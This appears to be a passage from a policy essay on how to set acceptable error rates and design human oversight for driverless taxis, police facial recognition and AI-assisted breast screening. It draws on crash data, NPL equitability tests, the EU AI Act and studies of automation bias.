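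Behaviour is easier to test beforehand, but the department then has to assume that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. Driving examiners know which habits get people into trouble, but a car could satisfy an examiner and still have a fault that no person has, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. That seems right, because two assessors could easily disagree about whether a car had responded to a hazard "proactively".

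### What the crash figures show

Crash rates measure outcomes, which a behavioural test does not. Nearly all the useful figures concern Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

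The study was Waymo's own, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, they found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in four cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the results by city, which range from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco had 35 per cent fewer.

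Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The company raised the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, assuming that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

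The comparison matters more when a regulator looks at single cities.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |

Of the three cities, Phoenix was where Waymo's cars had their lowest rate of injury crashes, but their largest advantage over human drivers was in San Francisco, because human drivers there have many more such crashes. A rule that demanded 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than local drivers would accept the cars in San Francisco and reject them in Phoenix, even though they hurt fewer people per mile in Phoenix. To avoid this, a regulator could also set an absolute limit.

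All these studies use ordinary human drivers as the benchmark, which Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) criticizes as too low. This objection is probably not decisive for Waymo, since careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average injury crash rate to do as well. It is stronger for companies with a smaller safety advantage, but little is known about those. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares types of crash, not crashes per mile.

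How far the results apply elsewhere is also uncertain. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the elected members of the London Assembly Transport Committee were unconvinced that safety figures from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads. Under the draft Statement, any comparison should be with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places. Nobody seems to have published crash rates for such drivers, so a company would first have to estimate them.

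### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are the harm people fear most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. A short calculation called the rule of three shows how much driving is needed.

Suppose a car has a constant death rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *N* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*rN*) when *r* is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* at which a record without any deaths would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

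e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*N*.

After 100 million miles without a death, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per 100 million, well above the human average in the United States. To show that a fleet is no worse than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company needs 250 million miles without a single death (3 / 0.000000012).

The distance depends on the year chosen for comparison, because it increases as human driving gets safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the 2022 rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 224 million miles. The federal road safety agency's estimate was 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. The 2025 rate raises the distance to about 283 million miles. With the invented figures for careful drivers used earlier, the target would be 0.76, and the company would need almost 400 million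 miles.

The test is also very strict. A fleet as safe as the average driver would expect three deaths in 250 million miles and would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A fleet five times safer would expect 0.6 deaths and would still fail almost half the time. After one death, the company could still make the same claim, but it would need 395 million miles in total because the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*N*.

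The simple rule does not apply to Waymo's 271 million miles because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, since it includes motorways and country roads. And Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles, so some of the evidence is about versions no longer in use.

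A regulator can get an answer much sooner by measuring more frequent harms. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. The regulator can use serious injuries as an early indicator as long as the cars have no rare fault that kills without first causing many injuries. To check for such faults, it has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations and the company's safety case (a structured argument that the car is safe).

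### False alerts and base rates in policing

Live facial recognition has no obvious human comparison, as no officer could memorise 10,000 faces, so police use a fixed limit. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by not on the watchlist should trigger a false alert.

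As with the sepsis alarm, a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts if few wanted people pass the camera. Suppose 100,000 people walk past and the false alert rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the guidance. The system will raise 10 false alerts. If the crowd includes 20 people on the watchlist and the software recognises 90 per cent of them, it will also raise 18 correct alerts. Ten of the 28 alerts, or 36 per cent, will be false.

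If only two wanted people pass, 10 of about 12 alerts will be wrong. Even with 20 wanted people in the crowd, a system at the limit in the guidance would produce 100 false alerts and 18 correct ones. A limit on false alerts per passer-by therefore does not protect people from a system whose alerts are mostly wrong. A second limit, on the share of alerts that are wrong, would protect them and discourage police from using the cameras where they have little reason to expect anyone on the list.

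Recent results from British forces differ for this reason among others:

- **Metropolitan Police:** 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, according to Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. None led to an arrest.
- **Sussex Police:** 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all of them correct by the force's account, as Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports.
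- **British Transport Police:** one false alert and no correct ones from over 330,000 faces at London stations, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

The transport police had a false alert rate about 300 times lower than the guidance allows, but all of their alerts were false. The Met had 12 false alerts, a rate of about 1 in 250,000. The guidance would have allowed it 3,000, so the limit hardly constrains a force with good software and strict settings.

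Operational figures also leave out wanted people the system failed to recognise, because nobody knows they were there. Correct alerts are not always useful either. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* records eight correct alerts in the city centre on 5 January 2026, of which three led to an arrest and five to no action.

### Thresholds and ethnic groups

To measure missed matches, testers need to know who is in the crowd. In 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, used about 400 volunteers, mostly actors and extras but also some police cadets. They each walked past police cameras around ten times during real deployments in London and Cardiff. The testers later ran the video against about 180,000 custody photographs, many more than on a real watchlist, so that errors would be frequent enough to count. They then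 scaled down the false alert rates, since a list a tenth as long produces about a tenth as many false alerts.

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested the software used by the Met and South Wales Police. At its default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist, with about 1 false alert per 6,000 passers-by for a list of 10,000. At 0.56 it recognised 94 per cent, but false alerts rose to about 1 in 1,500. Of the 33 volunteers who triggered a false alert against the full set of photographs, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made 29 per cent of the walks. At 0.64 there were no false alerts, but the software recognised only 79 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist. The Met says it typically uses 0.64, so it accepts missing perhaps one wanted person in five.

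In March 2026 the NPL published results for another product, Corsight Apollo 4, using the same video. The table shows the expected results for a watchlist of 18,000. The figures for Black women at thresholds of 55 and 60 are the rates the NPL observed, with its scaling applied.

| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | False alerts, all passers-by | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
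| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 63 | 83% | None observed | None observed |

White women had no false alerts at any of these thresholds. At 50, the software meets the College's limit on average but clearly exceeds it for Black women, and the NPL judged it "not equitable" at that setting. At 55, the NPL judged the software equitable because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

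That second verdict is weak evidence of equal treatment. Only seven false alerts remained at 55, and three volunteers caused all of them, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. The figures for Black women are also uncertain because the test included only 60. In the row without false alerts, the true rate may still be above zero. The volunteers made almost 4,000 walks, so by the rule of three the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,300 against the full set, or 1 in 13,000 for a list of 18,000. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people walked past repeatedly.

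### Who bears the harm

The NPL counts a difference between groups as acceptable if its effect on the people concerned is negligible. With a watchlist of 1,800 and a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 3,700, so the NPL calls the system equitable even though the false alerts still fall mainly on them. This view has some merit, because the distribution of a harm matters less if almost nobody suffers it. But police usually deploy the cameras more than once, and may return to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly. A Black woman who passed such a camera twice a day for a year would expect about 0.2 false alerts.

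The Met's own figures show the same pattern on a small scale. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in a year were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random, however, the chance of eight or more out of ten being Black would be below 5 per cent unless about half or more of the passers-by were Black. The Met may have used a different test. Although it makes no difference to the person stopped, the watchlist may be more to blame than the software, since a list with many Black faces creates more chances of falsely matching Black passers-by.

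Even the figures for each group are averages over people whose risks differ widely. False alerts cluster on individuals who happen to resemble someone on the watchlist, and all seven false alerts came from just three volunteers. Most people's risk is close to zero, but a few face it every time they pass a camera. A police force could limit the harm by recording false alerts and removing any watchlist image that keeps producing them.

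Averages can hide harm to particular groups in the other domains too. A driverless fleet that protected its passengers very well but hit slightly more pedestrians could reduce total injuries, but pedestrians would face more risk without sharing the benefit. Under the draft Statement of Safety Principles, developers should therefore avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Waymo's figures show no such increase, as injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each fell by more than 80 per cent. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, though it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue.

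### Who may set the rate

The people who set the tolerated rate have different kinds of authority. Researchers chose MASAI's 20 per cent margin, and a screening programme can insist on a stricter one before it buys the software. In British transport, Parliament chose the standard and a minister must consult on the details. London's transport authority must also consent before the government can permit a driverless passenger service in the city. In policing, a professional body suggests a limit, and the police choose the threshold that determines how many people they wrongly flag.

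A dispute over another police tool shows the risk in the last arrangement. British forces use retrospective facial recognition to search the Police National Database for faces from sources such as shop cameras. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that when the NPL tested this tool at a low threshold, false positive rates were 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council had ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later.

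The forces had a real interest, because some of the lost matches could have helped solve crimes. But they were weighing their own lost leads against a risk to other people, whom nobody represented. Outside supervision did not make up for this. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner expressed disappointment that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm. According to its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the police can use the algorithm at settings without significant differences between groups.

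The Met won a judicial review of its policy on live facial recognition, but a ruling that a force has acted lawfully does not determine how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each arrest. Big Brother Watch objects that Parliament has never passed a law specifically on the technology. The police point to the arrests they have made and to polls showing public support, but a majority who are seldom wrongly flagged may accept a rate of false matches that the affected minority would reject.

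If Parliament wrote a number into statute, even an ambitious limit could soon become far too lax as software improves. It seems better for an elected body to decide which harms count, how much of each is tolerable and how unevenly they may fall, and to review those limits regularly. Engineers and police can then find the threshold that meets those limits. Whoever changes the threshold should have to publish the old and new settings, with the expected false alerts for each group.

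## Designing human oversight

In the MASAI trial, radiologists decided which women to recall, and when British police use live facial recognition, an officer judges each alert before stopping anyone. The safety of both systems depends partly on how well these people make their decisions. A requirement for human oversight has to specify who steps in, at what point, and how many of the system's errors they need to catch. The number of errors is the hardest to specify, because someone checking a good system can easily add more errors than they remove.

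### Before, during or after

A person can approve each output before it takes effect, as a radiologist does with a score. This gives the most control over individual cases, but it takes staff time for every case and is possible only where the decision can wait.

A person can also supervise a running system and intervene when something looks wrong. One supervisor can cover many decisions this way, but must either notice problems unprompted or rely on the system to report them.

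The remaining option is to review decisions after they have taken effect. That is too late to protect the first patient or passer-by affected, but it can reveal patterns that nobody sees in a single case, such as a watchlist photograph that keeps matching the wrong people.

Organisations often combine these forms, and readers cannot tell from the phrase "human in the loop" which they have chosen or why. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues on the different jobs the human may have: correcting errors, justifying decisions, answering for them, or slowing the process down. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another, so the requirement should state which job the person is there to do.

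### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act turns the principle into a list of abilities. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider either builds these measures into the product or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

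- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

An extra rule bars deployers of remote biometric identification from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a police force may never have to follow it.

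The article describes what overseers should be able to do but doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes responsibility for the bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer controls much of what produces the bias, such as how many cases a reader must get through in an hour.

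Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt prepared for their obligations under the Act.

### Tracking and tracing

Lists of abilities do not define control. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" because they feared that armies would claim that a soldier who pressed a button whenever a light came on was in control. Starting from that debate, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control in 2018.

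The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if the morally relevant facts changed. Software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs failed this condition. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Software that scored mammograms partly by recognising which clinic's machine had taken them would have the same defect, even if it performed well in tests.

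The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must do both, so the condition is not met if the engineers know the system's limits but regard its use as the customer's business, while the customer accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. This can happen even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning.

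Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of decision. A driverless taxi can be under meaningful control if it responds to a child near the kerb as careful people would want, and if identifiable people at the company understand its limits and take responsibility for them. The surroundings can also help, since a car that handles cyclists poorly is easier to control on roads without them.

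The conditions for meaningful human control do not specify whose reasons a system should track. A facial recognition system could track a police commander's reasons perfectly without tracking those of passers-by at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and treat meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer checks all 10,000. The reviewer can correct wrong outputs but can also overturn right ones.

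| | Stronger reviewer | Weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 20% |
| Errors removed | 100 | 40 |
| Errors added (1% of 9,800 correct outputs) | 98 | 98 |
| Errors left | 198 | 258 |

The stronger reviewer read 10,000 cases to remove two errors, while the weaker one increased the number of errors by 29 per cent.

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

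*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), or *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With 2 per cent of outputs wrong, the right-hand side is 49, so to reduce errors the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. If the system improves until only 0.5 per cent of outputs are wrong, the required ratio rises to 199. The stronger reviewer would then remove 25 errors and add about 100. A reviewer who reduced errors when the system was mediocre can therefore increase them once it is good, even if the reviewer's own performance stays the same.

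Review can still be worthwhile, because some errors matter more than others. If the reviewer catches 100 missed cancers but adds 98 needless recalls, most people would think the review well worth doing. The reviewer also doesn't need to see every case. If the software can pick out 1,000 uncertain cases that contain 120 of the 200 errors, the stronger reviewer removes 60 errors and adds only about 9. The other 80 errors go unreviewed, so this approach depends on how well the software estimates its uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that each output is either right or wrong, which is seldom true of a long written report.

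### Medicine

Radiologists have years of training, can usually take a second look, and could read the image without software. Few overseers work under better conditions, yet the share of errors radiologists catch can fall sharply when the software is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating 20 per cent of the time,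 moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

No patient's health depended on these readings, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they are at work. On the other hand, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made the radiologists suspicious. Software used in clinics is wrong far less often, so its users have less reason to doubt it.

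Other experiments suggest that the size of the effect depends on the task. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly reported no cancer, and that readers looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the software had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the software but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experience seems to protect people more against false alarms in this task than against wrong categories in Dratsch's, but with so few readers the difference could be chance.

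Which decision researchers measure also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw wrong risk estimates alongside breast images. In 19.4 per cent of the cases in which they had classified the image correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. A hospital that tested only how well its doctors classified images would miss these errors.

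Doctors sometimes overrule AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that radiologists reading second were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader, at 80.8 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent with a human first reader, because the software raised more false alarms at the threshold chosen.

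A slower problem is that doctors who rely on software for years may lose the skill to oversee it. The best-known evidence comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

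The examinations were not assigned at random, so the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) pointed out that the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with and without software. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. In a reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

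A larger study has since not found the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after they gave it up. Inexperienced doctors found such growths more often while they had the software, but showed no significant gain or loss once it was gone.

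The two studies are compatible. Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using the software in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may be real but temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a large fall, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. A separate three-year study found no decline in unassisted detection, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors also improve with practice over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues note, and that could hide a loss of skill.

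Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) that such a decline is not harmful in itself. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things. This becomes unsafe, they say, only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the software is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. These precautions are modest enough to adopt before anyone has settled whether the decline is itself harmful.

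Radiologists using the mammogram software could record their own opinion before they see its output, at least for a share of the images. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved joint decisions. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch also suggests showing radiologists the probability of each output and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

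The clinic also needs a procedure for disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replacing the second radiologist with AI was non-inferior once people had arbitrated the disagreements. Arbitration takes time, and in a Swedish trial of a similar arrangement the amount of arbitration rose by 38 per cent, although the number of independent human readings halved. Above all, the clinic should choose an arrangement that has been tested as a whole. MASAI measured what radiologists and software achieved together, so its results include the effect of any automation bias the radiologists had.

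### Transport

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to prevent needless hard stops, and had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking in automated mode. The operator, who had been looking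 at a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly, and doing too little about operators becoming complacent when a car usually drives well. Months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

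Uber's arrangement relied on a person to watch for a rare event for hours and then react at once, which people do badly. A person may well need a second and a half to look up, understand the scene and brake. At 44 miles per hour, a car travels about 30 metres in that time before it begins to slow. Green quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this kind of supervision "an impossible task". Better operators would have helped, but the software needed to be able to brake without them.

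Driverless taxis no longer have this monitor. If something fails, the car has to reach a safe stop by itself, and people in a remote centre help only with situations it cannot resolve. A Waymo car sends them its camera images and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and an assistant answers or proposes a path. The software keeps control of the driving and can reject the proposal.

Remote assistance works for a blocked street or a confusing row of traffic cones, where the car can wait. It cannot prevent a collision two seconds away, because the car will have hit or avoided the obstacle before the assistant has received and understood the images. The assistant can also misread the images and give wrong advice, so the car has to keep checking for hazards while it follows that advice.

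Remote assistance also depends on how many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every five hours and each request takes two minutes. On average, about seven assistants are busy. If every car starts asking once every ten minutes, the company needs 200. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation. According to Waymo, the surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

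A driverless taxi needs software that can handle every emergency without a person, and enough remote staff for the worst hour of the year. There must be a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer from those staff. Passengers need a way to make the car pull over, and police and firefighters need a way to move it. Somebody at the company must have the authority to take the whole fleet off the road, for example in a flood or after an unexplained crash. People exercise most of their meaningful control through decisions like these, which they can make with time to think.

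### Policing

An officer who receives a facial recognition alert has more time to respond than the operator in Tempe but much less than a radiologist, because the person flagged is walking away. People are also generally worse than they expect at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger.

The most detailed evidence on how often officers reject alerts dates from 2018 and 2019, when Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials. They could analyse 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 of them (38 per cent) as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the people then disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, of whom 8 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not. Green cites this study as finding that officers judged matches correct at three times the actual rate.

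If the 16 dismissed alerts were all false, the officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, slightly more than the stronger reviewer in the example. Most of the people they stopped were still the wrong ones, because the software produced so many false alerts that oversight of average quality could not make up for them.

Today's software raises far fewer false alerts, so these percentages no longer apply. Police forces mostly publish the numbers of alerts, false alerts and arrests, which do not show how often officers dismiss an alert on sight or how often they dismiss a correct one. In one year, none of the Met's 12 false alerts led to an arrest. This suggests that its later checks, such as asking people who they are, work, but an officer may already have stopped someone by then. If nearly all alerts are correct, officers also have less and less reason to doubt the next one.

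The two-person rule in Article 14 would help if the two officers judge separately. Suppose each officer rejects half of the false alerts. Two independent officers would let a quarter of them through, but if the second just agrees with the first, half still get through. Two independent officers would also lose more correct alerts, almost 10 per cent if each wrongly rejects 5 per cent. That loss seems well worth accepting for a minor offence, but a force could reasonably decide otherwise for someone who poses an immediate threat, provided it did so in advance and in writing.

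Before a deployment, officers should know roughly what share of alerts will be correct, since this depends on the crowd and the watchlist as well as the software. They need a short list of things to check, such as age, height and visible scars, and a rule that an alert alone never justifies an arrest. They must be free to let someone walk on without having to justify it to a supervisor who counts stops. The force should record rejected alerts as carefully as accepted ones, and the officer in charge should have to end the deployment if false alerts exceed a set number.

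### Oversight as an excuse

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 require human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people, not just particular reviewers, cannot do what any of these policies require. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and when American judges overrule a risk score, they often detain someone whose score favoured release.

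Policies that require human oversight can do harm, because they make it easier to adopt a flawed system. Officials worried about errors or bias hear that a person will have the final say, and stop asking whether the agency should use the system at all. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

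Oversight also shifts blame from the people who make or choose a system to the lower-ranking staff who trust its results. After a facial recognition search led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although the chief had elsewhere put the system's error rate at 96 per cent.

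Green's argument is strong for policing and the courts, where agencies rarely test how people and software perform together. It is weaker for breast screening, where researchers have run such tests and some arrangements have passed. Green also mentions a child welfare agency whose staff did override many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight does not always fail. Green further argues that good oversight would do some harm by lending legitimacy to systems that are unjust even when accurate. That is true, but it is equally true of accuracy tests and every other safeguard. It hardly justifies poor oversight, though it is a reason to decide first whether to use the system.

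### Testing the overseers

One reply to Green is to stop assuming that oversight works and to test it. Crick proposes asking whether the reviewer has real permission and practical power to act in the time available, and the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has likewise rejected a person's mere presence as sufficient. An organisation can turn this into four questions about any reviewer:

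- **Authority:** When did someone last overrule the system, and what happened to them afterwards?
- **Time:** How long does a proper check take, and how long do reviewers actually spend?
- **Information:** Does the reviewer see anything relevant that the system did not use?
- **Independence:** Does the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the output, and can they disagree without loss?

It is easy to get the human overseer's authority wrong. An override button satisfies Article 14 on paper, but McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that existing systems penalise the person who uses it. A radiologist who recalls more women than the software advises may look slow in the clinic's statistics, while nobody will count the cancers that other radiologists missed by agreeing with the software.

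These four questions identify arrangements that cannot work, but a reviewer could pass all of them and still catch only a fifth of the errors. Counting overrides does not reveal this weakness. The weaker reviewer in the example overrules the system 138 times and is wrong in 98 of those cases. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping, and by that measure this reviewer would appear independent.

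Planted test cases measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airports have long inserted images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could mix in old mammograms with known diagnoses, each given a wrong score, and withdraw them before they affect anyone's care. A police force could show officers pairs of similar faces that belong to different people, away from the street so that nobody gets stopped by mistake.

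The tests have to be fairly large. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 36 to 64 per cent. Measuring wrongful overrides takes even more cases. By the rule of three, a reviewer has to pass 300 correct outputs without overturning any before the hospital can conclude that the wrongful override rate is below 1 per cent. The tests may also overstate how many errors the reviewer catches in normal work, because people tend to miss more when errors are rare, and planting errors makes them more common.

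Green proposes shifting the burden of justification to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show by experiment that staff can oversee it as proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

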